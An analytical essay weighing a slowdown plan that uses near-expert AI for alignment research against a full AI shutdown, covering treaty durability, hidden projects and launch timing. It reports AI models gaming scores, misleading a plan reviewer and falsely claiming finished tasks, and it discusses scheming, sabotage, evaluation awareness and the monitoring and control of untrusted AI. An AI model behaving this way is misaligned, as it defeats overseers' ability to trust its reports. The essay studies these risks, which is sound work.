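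Soares nevertheless hopes for a switch to Plan S. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says that trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to make that switch. This is a reason for supporters of a shutdown to help with Plan A's early steps, such as counting chips and building inspection equipment. It is a weaker reason to go on to top-expert-level AI, because by then the evidence might come from an AI that people could no longer switch off.

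### The argument for Plan A over Plan S

The case for Plan A depends on whether alignment is likely to be solved before the deal collapses. Lifland guesses that the deal has a 35 to 40% chance of collapsing or becoming largely ineffective within five years, which is about 9% a year. If solving alignment would take 20 years without better AI, and better AI would make the work five times as fast, Plan A needs the deal to last four years and Plan S needs it to last 20. If the risk stayed at 9% a year, the deal would last long enough in about 69 cases out of 100 under Plan A and 15 under Plan S. Plan S would then succeed more often only if Plan A's more capable AIs caused it to fail in more than 54 of those 69 cases.

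With a 1% risk of failure each year, the numbers would be 96 and 82, and spoiling 15 successes would be enough to put Plan S ahead. If better AI did not speed up alignment research at all, Plan A would have no advantage to set against its dangers. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that unfinished work is worthless and that the risk never changes, but it shows which facts matter most. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

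1. **AI short of superintelligence can safely do useful alignment work.** Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

2. **Any deal may fail within a decade or so.** If one could reliably last for 50 years, there would be much less reason to hurry.

3. **What people build in the meantime does not make failure much worse.** Plan A's extra chips and better AI would be available to whoever broke the deal, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* contains the objection that even a few days' delay in destroying a cheat's data centres could be fatal.

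4. **Regulators can tell safe steps from unsafe ones.** Any plan that ends in superintelligence needs this eventually, but Plan A needs it sooner and over and over again, while companies are pressing to go on.

5. **Governments would accept Plan A at least as readily as Plan S.** Plan A offers them growth and new technology, though "don't train new AI" is a much easier rule to explain to voters.

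## Whether near-superhuman AI can help align its successors

The premise that AI short of superintelligence can safely do useful alignment work combines three claims: that people can use such AI without a catastrophe, that the AI will do honest work, and that people can tell good alignment research from bad. The more fragile the deal, the less likely these claims need to be for Plan A to beat a shutdown. In the calculation, if the deal has a 9% yearly risk of failing, each claim needs about a 60% chance of being true, given the others. If the yearly risk is 1%, each needs about a 95% chance.

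### Why supporters want AI researchers

The main reason to use near-superhuman AIs for alignment is the amount of work they could do. One co-author of *AI 2040* thinks alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion honest AIs that thought 100 times as fast as people.

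The work would still slow down wherever it depended on human judgment. Suppose alignment would take people 20 years without AI, and AI can do its share of the work 100 times as fast.

| Share of the work that only people can do | Time to finish | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 years | 17 times |
| 20% | 4.2 years | 5 times |
| 50% | 10.1 years | 2 times |

The five-fold speed-up in the earlier comparison of Plans A and S therefore assumes that people need to do at most about a fifth of the work. Faster AI would barely change this limit, because if people had to do a fifth, the job would take four years even if the AIs finished their share instantly.

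Under Plan A, researchers could also study top-expert-level AI, which would be much like the systems they fear. The co-author argues that if the world had paused AI for many years before anyone invented the transformer, people would have had to discard most of what they learned about safety. But Kokotajlo thinks AI designs may change several more times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could make Plan A's findings obsolete in the same way.

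The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that people should first aim for an easier target than an aligned superintelligence: AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and the AI could then help align one. AI companies already expect to make AI more capable by automating the research first. The argument is a good reason to try, though it doesn't show that people can reach even the easier target. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot", but accepts that research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough to solve alignment.

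The same co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% under Plan A, 50% under a crude slowdown and 20% in a race. These estimates rest largely on how much relevant safety work people could do in each case. The crude slowdown holds back all AI research equally, because regulators can't tell safety work from work that makes AI more capable. A shutdown that made room for safety research would presumably do better, so the 45-point gap overstates Plan A's advantage over Plan S. The 95% also assumes that governments follow the scenario's path and carry it out well. The remaining 5% is too small to include the roughly 20% chance the co-author elsewhere gives to a covert project overtaking the legal ones or coming close enough to force their hand.

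As Kokotajlo describes it, Plan A would build trust in stages. At first people would not trust the AIs and would rely on containment and monitoring to prevent serious harm. Developers would use better data, redesigned training and tools for looking inside models to make top-expert-level AIs that were honest and cooperative, though nobody could guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of those AIs would then do alignment research, aiming to design new systems that people could understand much better, or even prove safe. Nobody would go on to superintelligence until that was done.

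### Using it without a catastrophe

Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong writer who leans towards a shutdown, says sceptics mainly worry that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous and untrustworthy to use. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of the best experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. Both could be right, in which case every AI worth having as an alignment researcher would be dangerous, and Plan A would depend on getting good work from a dangerous AI under guard.

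*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who define two levels of AI capability. The first is the lowest level at which AI could take over AI research and safety work, if people could trust it. The second is the highest level at which people can still control an AI they don't trust. If AI reaches the first level before the second, people can stop there and study it while they can still control it. If AI passes the second level first, they can't get the help they need without taking a large risk.

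Greenblatt and Larsen would normally stop at the first of these levels. Stopping earlier would mean less capable help, and stopping later might add danger without much more research, because people would have to hold the AIs back until they understood the AIs' work. This is a significant concession from supporters of using AIs as researchers, since human understanding could become the limit long before AI stopped improving. The notes are for Plan C, in which a company is 1 to 12 months ahead, and Greenblatt and Larsen concede that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result. Plan A would apply much the same strategy with years to spare, and could stop sooner if control looked doubtful.

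Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that people could use roughly human-level AI without first knowing how to align it reliably. Developers would run half a dozen or more largely independent tests on each model. If a test showed signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. A model not much smarter than its testers would struggle to fool all the tests at once. But repeated attempts also favour models whose faults the tests can't detect. The essay expects the method to start failing once AI is far better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. Top-expert-level AI is close to that limit and, by definition, would already match or beat its best testers.

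A passed test is less reassuring the more often training goes wrong. Suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the figure rises to about 91%. So the same results could reasonably satisfy Anthropic but not Nate Soares, who expects nearly every attempt with modern methods to go wrong.

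Plan A would also need this to work for years at many companies. A critic who replied to Lifland doubted that dozens of companies would use the best available safeguards every time. If 30 companies each had an independent 0.5% chance of a catastrophic lapse in any year, the chance of at least one lapse in five years would be 53%. With a yearly chance of 0.1% each, it would be 14%. A shutdown would mostly avoid these risks, since no company would have such AI.

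### What AI researchers have done so far

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an alignment problem, a small version of the one people face in supervising AI smarter than they are. A weak model labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot answers was better, and often made mistakes. The copies of Claude had to find a way to train a stronger model on these labels so that it outperformed the weak one.

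The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If the teacher was right 60% of the time, and the stronger model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that reached 75% would score 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The AIs proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. After another five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

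The AIs could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test, and their results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. Another method did well on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the AIs' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic suspects that its first trial was too simple, but also says that the AIs tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

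A larger experiment in August gave stronger results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of retraining a small model. They could train it for only about half an hour at a time on one chip, and could not simply copy a stronger model's behaviour.

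Chen and colleagues measured each fault with several benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction by which it narrowed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a single benchmark without improvement reduced the overall score to zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the top method improved results on a further benchmark that the AIs had never seen. Most of the gains also held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

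The AIs beat the best human idea for every fault on which people competed, taking 6.4 hours on average. The 28 participants had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The contest was uneven because the participants could not test and revise their ideas, while the AIs' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. But starting from a human idea did not improve the AIs' results. For well-measured faults, human ideas no longer seem to be what limits progress.

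In an experiment closer to what Plan A needs, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, but it was working directly to raise the model's score on this audit, which covered only the ten faults. The experiment shows that AI can do a good deal of today's alignment work on a close successor. It doesn't show what would happen with a much smarter one, or whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

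A shutdown would not have to give up all of this help. A half-hour run on one chip uses about a five-thousandth of the computation that would require permission under MIRI's draft treaty, so that limit would not stop most of the August experiments. Losing access to models as capable as Opus 4.8 would be a bigger obstacle. If people could keep using them, the case for Plan A would have to rest on the extra help from more capable AI.

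### Problems a computer can check

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these subjects, companies can automatically score millions of attempts and use the scores for training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

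Mathematicians can also trust a formal proof without trusting its author, because a program can check every step. If researchers could turn alignment into theorems, even a dishonest AI might produce work that people could safely use. This is the appeal of provably safe systems. But somebody would first have to define "safe" and then decide whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI in the real world, because a proof checker can't do either.

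AI does less well when the work has no clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* describes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design, had trouble backing out of dead ends, managed resources badly and drifted from their instructions. Two cases from July are not much evidence about the AI of 2035, but they support another objection from Lifland's critic, who thinks the best alignment research is not limited by the kind of work AI does well or soon will.

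The April experiment gives some reason to doubt that objection. Researchers often say that AI lacks "taste", or a sense of which ideas will work, but the AIs succeeded with several approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. If experiments are cheap enough, trying many ideas may make up for poor taste. This works only if the experiments have a score that separates good ideas from bad ones. In both Anthropic experiments, people chose the problem and built the score, and Anthropic now expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

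### Cheating and sabotage

The AIs in these experiments sometimes cheated. In April they found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat but had predicted none of these tricks. The researchers patched the ones they found, and the AIs discovered others.

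In August a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most cases the AI had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners involved cheating. The 2.4% is a minimum, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. The final reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, so it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their AIs were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

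Cheating for a better score is different from scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. A scheming AI might sabotage safety research or hold back its best ideas. Other researchers could discover a sabotaged experiment by repeating it, but nobody would notice that the AI had withheld an idea. Carlsmith sees two ways forward: preventing scheming, or getting good research even from AIs that scheme. Preventing scheming is part of the problem that the AIs are supposed to solve, so people would have to solve enough of it themselves before they could trust the AIs' help.

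### Telling good research from bad

Honest AIs could still lead people to approve a dangerous successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong even if AIs don't scheme. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the result implies about a more powerful AI is fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it.

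Alignment research has to end in a judgment about how likely it is that the next AI is scheming. Researchers can't check this judgment by giving that AI a real chance to do serious harm. In other sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to drop the idea. If people wrongly approved a superintelligence, they might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

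Research can reach the wrong conclusion even if every test is run correctly, because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming, and they run ten tests. An honest AI always passes, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming AI would pass every test if the assumption were false. The chance that the AI is scheming is then about 1 in 40, or 100 times higher. More tests that share the assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

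Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI does the work. Training rewards AI for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can read. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. Later, the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

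Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. The conceptual work worries him more, since people can often check it only by thinking about it, and human experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good. His plan fits the evidence of 2026 fairly well, because AI has made the most progress on the experimental work he would automate first. The plan still depends on whether success with experiments makes the conceptual questions easier to judge.

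One approach is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill carries over to those they can't. Another is to break a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim until their disagreement narrows to a point a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues object that people who can't judge the final task can't confirm that the skill has carried over. They also doubt that debate can deal with evidence that rests on shared assumptions, like the ten tests. They suggest trying these methods on questions that experts can answer but beginners can't, to see whether beginners using them reach the right answer.

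*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* proposes that the field treat every safety finding as provisional until other teams have tried hard to refute it. Plan A would give those teams the time and, if companies published their research, the information they need. But this testing would increase the share of the work that depended on people, unless AIs also did most of the testing.

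Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help people judge an AI without relying on its behaviour or its arguments. Anthropic's *Bumpers* essay lists it as a possible test for misalignment, but acknowledges that current techniques show only part of how a model works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Neel Nanda described his team's turn towards practical problems that researchers can test on today's models. One influence on him was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends.

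Such a turn makes sense if superintelligence may be only a few years away, but practical results on today's models are still far from the understanding that a provably safe system would need. Plan A would give researchers time to aim for that understanding, and AIs might do much of the work. Plan S would also give them time, but the AIs they could use and study would be less capable.

### Soares's objection and the switch to Plan S

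Soares agrees with much of *AI 2040* and calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he expects people and AIs to reach the wrong answers together, because the right answer would be unwelcome. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says the right answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods and that people should back off, but he expects them to push on anyway.

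Some recent evidence makes this more worrying. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since come out, and behavior on coding tasks may not carry over to alignment research. But if Soares is right, developers will be asking AI for something it can't deliver, and they will need it to admit that rather than produce a convincing fake of the answer they hope for.

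The prediction depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If modern methods can work, people who decide to go ahead may be right. The argument from Bowkis and colleagues should worry even people who are optimistic about alignment, because it requires only that reviewers miss some important mistakes. They still think researchers might solve the problem, and they propose experiments that could help. Soares offers no comparable test of his view, though a long run of failures under Plan A would support it.

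Such failures are also why he doesn't reject Plan A completely. He can imagine people who were "especially competent and especially lucky" heeding the warning signs and switching to Plan S. Anthropic's *Bumpers* essay describes one possible warning, in which a model keeps failing in the same ways after repeated retraining. Developers would then change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment did not seem achievable. Carlsmith, who is much more optimistic than Soares, also thinks automated research could produce evidence that people should stop.

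Evidence that a safety method fails should be easier to check than evidence that it works, because one experiment that other teams can repeat may be enough to show failure, while no single experiment can show that the method will work on a superintelligence. AI systems that do research might therefore be more useful for finding reasons to stop than for proving that it is safe to continue. This work could start now, with models that people can still switch off, and the findings would still be useful if the deal later failed.

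## How long an agreement would last

The case for Plan A over Plan S depends heavily on how soon an agreement is likely to fail. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the *AI 2040* team as writing that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The team advises readers to prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable, and Plan A if they expect it to be fragile and think more capable AI would be helpful and safe.

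### The odds of failure

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% risk that an agreement fails within five years, split about equally between deals that dissolve and deals that survive only on paper. He says his margin of error is wide. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team's figure for ten years is about 48%.

Together these figures imply that the deal becomes much less likely to fail as it ages. At the middle of Lifland's range, it has a 37.5% chance of failing in its first five years and a 62.5% chance of surviving them. If the next five years were just as risky, its chance of lasting all ten would be 62.5% of 62.5%, or 39%, and its chance of failing would be 61%. For the ten-year risk to be 48% instead, a deal that had survived five years must have only about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. Its yearly risk would fall from about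 9% to under 4%.

The risk of an agreement collapsing could plausibly fall over time. Fragile deals tend to fail early, so a deal that has lasted five years is more likely to be sturdy, even if nothing about it has changed. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests other reasons. Hidden chips would wear out or end up in buy-back schemes, intelligence agencies would have longer to look for them, and each change of staff at a secret site would add another person who might talk. More capable AI might also help. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a different comment, thinks there is about a two in three chance that top-expert-level AI could produce reliable lie detectors, which would make it much harder to keep a programme secret.

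If the yearly risk of collapse fell over time, Plan S would benefit more than Plan A because it needs the agreement to last longer. The earlier comparison assumed a steady risk of 9% a year, which gave Plan S a 15% chance of lasting the 20 years it needed. If the risk dropped to under 4% after the fifth year, that chance would rise to about 36%, while Plan A's chance of lasting its four years would stay at 69%. Plan S would then come out ahead if Plan A's more capable AIs caused failure in more than 33 of every 69 cases where its agreement lasted, rather than more than 54. But a shutdown would not get this benefit if the fall in risk depended on lie detectors and other technology invented by more capable AI.

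### Arms control, Iran and cloning

Arms control between Washington and Moscow is the usual comparison. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994, and its successor, New START, in force from 2011, capped long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, this arrangement held for decades until the war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an arrangement like this had a steady 9% yearly risk of ending, it would have only about a 7% chance of lasting the 28 years that this one did.

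New START had lost much of its effect well before then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, so for almost six years neither side could visit the other's bases to count the warheads the treaty limited.

An AI deal would resemble START in having two main parties, hardware to count and inspectors on site, but a cheat could gain far more. A hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, whereas a few dozen hidden warheads would not have let either side win a nuclear war, because the other would still have had hundreds with which to retaliate.

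The parties to an AI deal would also have less time to recover from a lapse. When the first START expired in December 2009, 14 months passed before New START came into force, and neither side gained much from the interval. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 15-fold in 14 months.

The nuclear deal with Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the deal barely lasted two years. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump took America out in 2018. The parallel with an AI deal is imperfect, because Iran had accepted most of the restrictions and America could leave without immediately facing a nuclear-armed Iran. A country that left an AI deal would immediately free its most dangerous competitor from its limits.

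Still, the Iranian case supports Friedman's main objection to Plan A. He argues that monitoring can help detect violations but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A would deliberately change that balance by helping Chinese companies catch up through published American research. A president might sign the deal while America was ahead, only for a successor to take office after China had drawn level. A ten-year deal that began in 2029 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

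Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would add outside help with disputes, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Scher and colleagues would also reach their full treaty in stages. Starting small is probably the better way to make an agreement last, but an intelligence explosion could begin while governments were still in the early stages.

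These two examples also make treaties look more fragile than they are, because people tend to cite treaties that ended. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Supporters of a shutdown point instead to human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. National laws, technical difficulty and widespread disgust have been enough without a binding worldwide treaty.

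But cloning was never very tempting, because a cloned child takes two decades to grow up and gives its country no advantage over others. AI already brings in large revenues and might bring military dominance. Society can also survive an occasional breach of a taboo on reproductive technology. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison and the taboo held. A ban on superintelligence might not survive the first successful violation. Nuclear power, which supporters of a shutdown also mention, is an even weaker precedent, because many countries kept building reactors.

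A shutdown would at first resemble arms control more than the taboo on cloning, because a powerful industry already wants to build what the shutdown would forbid. If it lasted long enough for the companies to close and their researchers to find other careers, it might become more like a taboo. Plan A would keep the industry and its lobbyists in business.

### Hidden projects

An agreement could also fail while everyone still appeared to be keeping it. The team's median estimate is that China could hide 0.5% of the world's AI compute, and one co-author thinks America could probably hide about as much. In the branch of *AI 2040* that follows a Chinese project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research.

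One reader couldn't understand why this project seemed to need until about 2043 to reach top-expert level, when the legal companies were only about a year from superintelligence at the time of the pause. The team answered that the project has only 500,000 chips, one two-hundredth of the 100 million that had been doing research. If computation were all that mattered, the project would need 200 years to do what the legal companies could have done in one. Better algorithms, both its own and other people's, bring this down to a little over a decade.

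The hidden project would get more of other people's work under some versions of Plan A than others. One co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computation used to train a model. The project could get the first half by learning the methods and the second by stealing the weights. The share of progress it could use is therefore the average of the rates at which methods and weights leak.

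| Version of Plan A | Algorithms and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress a hidden project could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The totals again depend on reading the first column as the share that leaks, although the co-author labels it as the share "defended".

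Suppose legal AI improves 10,000-fold during the deal, with progress measured in factors of ten. A hidden project that could use 38% of that progress would improve about 33-fold, compared with about ninefold at 24% and twofold at 7%. If it began with 0.5% of the legal projects' resources, even a 33-fold gain would take it to only about a sixth of their starting level, and it would have to make up the rest through its own discoveries. Openness would help a hidden project a lot, but probably not enough for it to win by copying alone.

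The co-author estimates a 20% risk that, within ten years, a hidden project would overtake the legal ones or force them to speed up. Another member of the team, citing the team's modelling, gives about a 10% chance that a project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040. The figures measure different things, because the first could include a project that other countries detect but that still forces them to speed up.

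The co-author worries more about a failing deal than about a hidden project. A failing deal seems to the co-author about two and a half times as likely, although its outcomes would be slightly better, by a factor of about 1.3. Combining these estimates, a failing deal accounts for nearly twice as much of the danger.

Under a shutdown, legal AI would stop improving while a hidden project kept advancing. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry is not very worried by this. He thinks spies would have more than a 70% chance of discovering such a project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. He adds that even a very capable AI would probably have to build robots, factories and more chips before it could challenge an army, and that other countries would notice this building in a world with little advanced computing. Under Plan A, the AI might take over some of the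 chips and robots that already existed instead.

As he understands it, most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would run out of hardware before it finished. A government could store spares, run its chips gently or try to make new ones in secret, but each would slow the project or make it easier to find. A hidden project under Plan A would face the same problem, so the scenario's 20% may be too high.

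### Cheaper training

Progress in ordinary technology could also make a long deal harder to verify. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train might eventually need only the kind of computers that universities own. Inspectors could then no longer make up for a lack of trust, because anyone might be hiding a few machines.

At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^22 a little over eight years from now, few enough that their treaty would not require permission to train it. The treaty's limits on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed progress to a fifth of the present rate, the same improvement would take more than forty years. Enforcing the limits on research would therefore do more to extend a shutdown than finding the last few chips.

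Keeping new methods secret would not be enough to preserve an agreement. If researchers found a way to run a superintelligence on a few machines and told only the American and Chinese governments, each could use the discovery without the other knowing. As one reader pointed out in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the agreement would then last only if both governments feared the AI so much that they refused to run it even when each suspected the other might.

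### The cost of waiting

Even if the agreement held, people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and ordinary causes of death while they waited. Astral Codex Ten argues that these dangers justify limiting the wait to decades, not centuries, which is close to Lifland's 30 to 100 years.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs the yearly risk from other dangers against the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than the other dangers reduce them. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The best time to launch would then be in about 38 years, when the AI risk had fallen to just under 1%.

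Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends much shorter waits because he considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 more years to live on average. A safe superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing them all.

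If AI becomes safer with time, people must choose when to launch it. Let *m*₀ be the current yearly risk of death (1 in 40), *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *k* the continuous rate at which research reduces AI risk. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch as soon as the AI risk is no higher than (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). If AI risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The table applies this formula to several starting points.

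| AI risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 5 years |

With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9 years for people alive today, but 38 years if the aim is to avoid extinction. Most readers probably care about both their own lives and the people who might come after them, and the formula doesn't show how to balance the two. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worries more that AI will kill him before he turns 65 than that it will come too late to save him.

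Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a system is ready, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its help. He advises moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, usually for months or a few years. This is a better argument for Plan A's second pause than for an early shutdown, although that pause lasts five years in the scenario and has no fixed limit.

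Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others in the same position will have replaced them. The danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because nobody could continue development elsewhere. MIRI's treaty, which either America or China could prolong, would be vulnerable to this. Bostrom finds it more attractive for a front runner to use up its lead by pausing, as in Plan C, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he accepts that current leads are only a few months.

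Lifland's estimates suggest that a deal is more likely to end too soon. Even if the yearly risk of it ending fell below 4% after five years, an agreement would have less than a one in five chance of lasting 38 years. When choosing the best launch date, governments would also have to consider what position they would be in if the deal ended early.

### When Plan A comes out ahead

A simple model shows how much risk would be worth taking to be better prepared for an early end. It needs five numbers:

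- *p* is the chance that the deal fails before people have solved alignment;
- *r* is the added risk of catastrophe from developing more capable AI during the deal;
- *a* is the chance of a good outcome if the deal fails under Plan A;
- *s* is the same chance under Plan S;
- *w* is the chance of a good outcome if the deal holds.

Plan S ends well with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Plan A ends well with probability (1 − *r*)(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*), because its more capable AI must first avoid causing a catastrophe. Plan A is therefore better when

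*r* < *p*(*a* − *s*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.9. Plan S would end well 60% of the time, and Plan A would end well 70% of the time if its AI added no risk. Plan A would still do better as long as *r*, the share of those successes lost to that risk, was below about 14%.

These inputs are only illustrative, but they produce a strict limit. The 30 companies in the earlier example, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic lapse, would use up almost all of the 14% in five years. On these numbers, people should lean towards Plan A if they trust the companies to do better than that, and towards Plan S if they don't.

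The formula assumes that *p* and *w* are the same under both plans, but they may well differ. Lifland guesses, though he isn't confident, that a shutdown is more likely to fail, because the better AI available under a slowdown could produce technology that helps hold the deal together. A shutdown also has to last longer if people have less help from AI with alignment. The team's estimates imply a yearly risk that falls over time, which gives a deal a 48% chance of failing within 10 years and a 64% chance within 20.

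Plan A may also fail more often than a halt. Under a halt, any large new training run is clearly a violation. Under Plan A, the two countries would have to agree on each new ceiling, and each increase could start a new dispute. If each of ten increases had a 2% chance of ending the deal, those disputes alone would give it an 18% chance of failing.

The reward for breaking the deal would also grow. On the default path in *A short summary of AI 2040*, superintelligence comes only two months after top-expert-level AI. A government that broke out of Plan A's second pause might therefore hope to win the race within months, while one that broke out of an early shutdown would start much further from superintelligence.

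The table shows how the limit changes with the chance of failure. The other numbers stay as they were.

| Case | Chance of failure, Plan A | Chance of failure, Plan S | Highest *r* at which Plan A is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| Both deals are more stable | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Both deals are less stable | 80% | 80% | 28% |
| Plan A needs 10 years and Plan S needs 20 | 48% | 64% | 27% |
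| The shutdown is much more stable | 50% | 33% | 0% |

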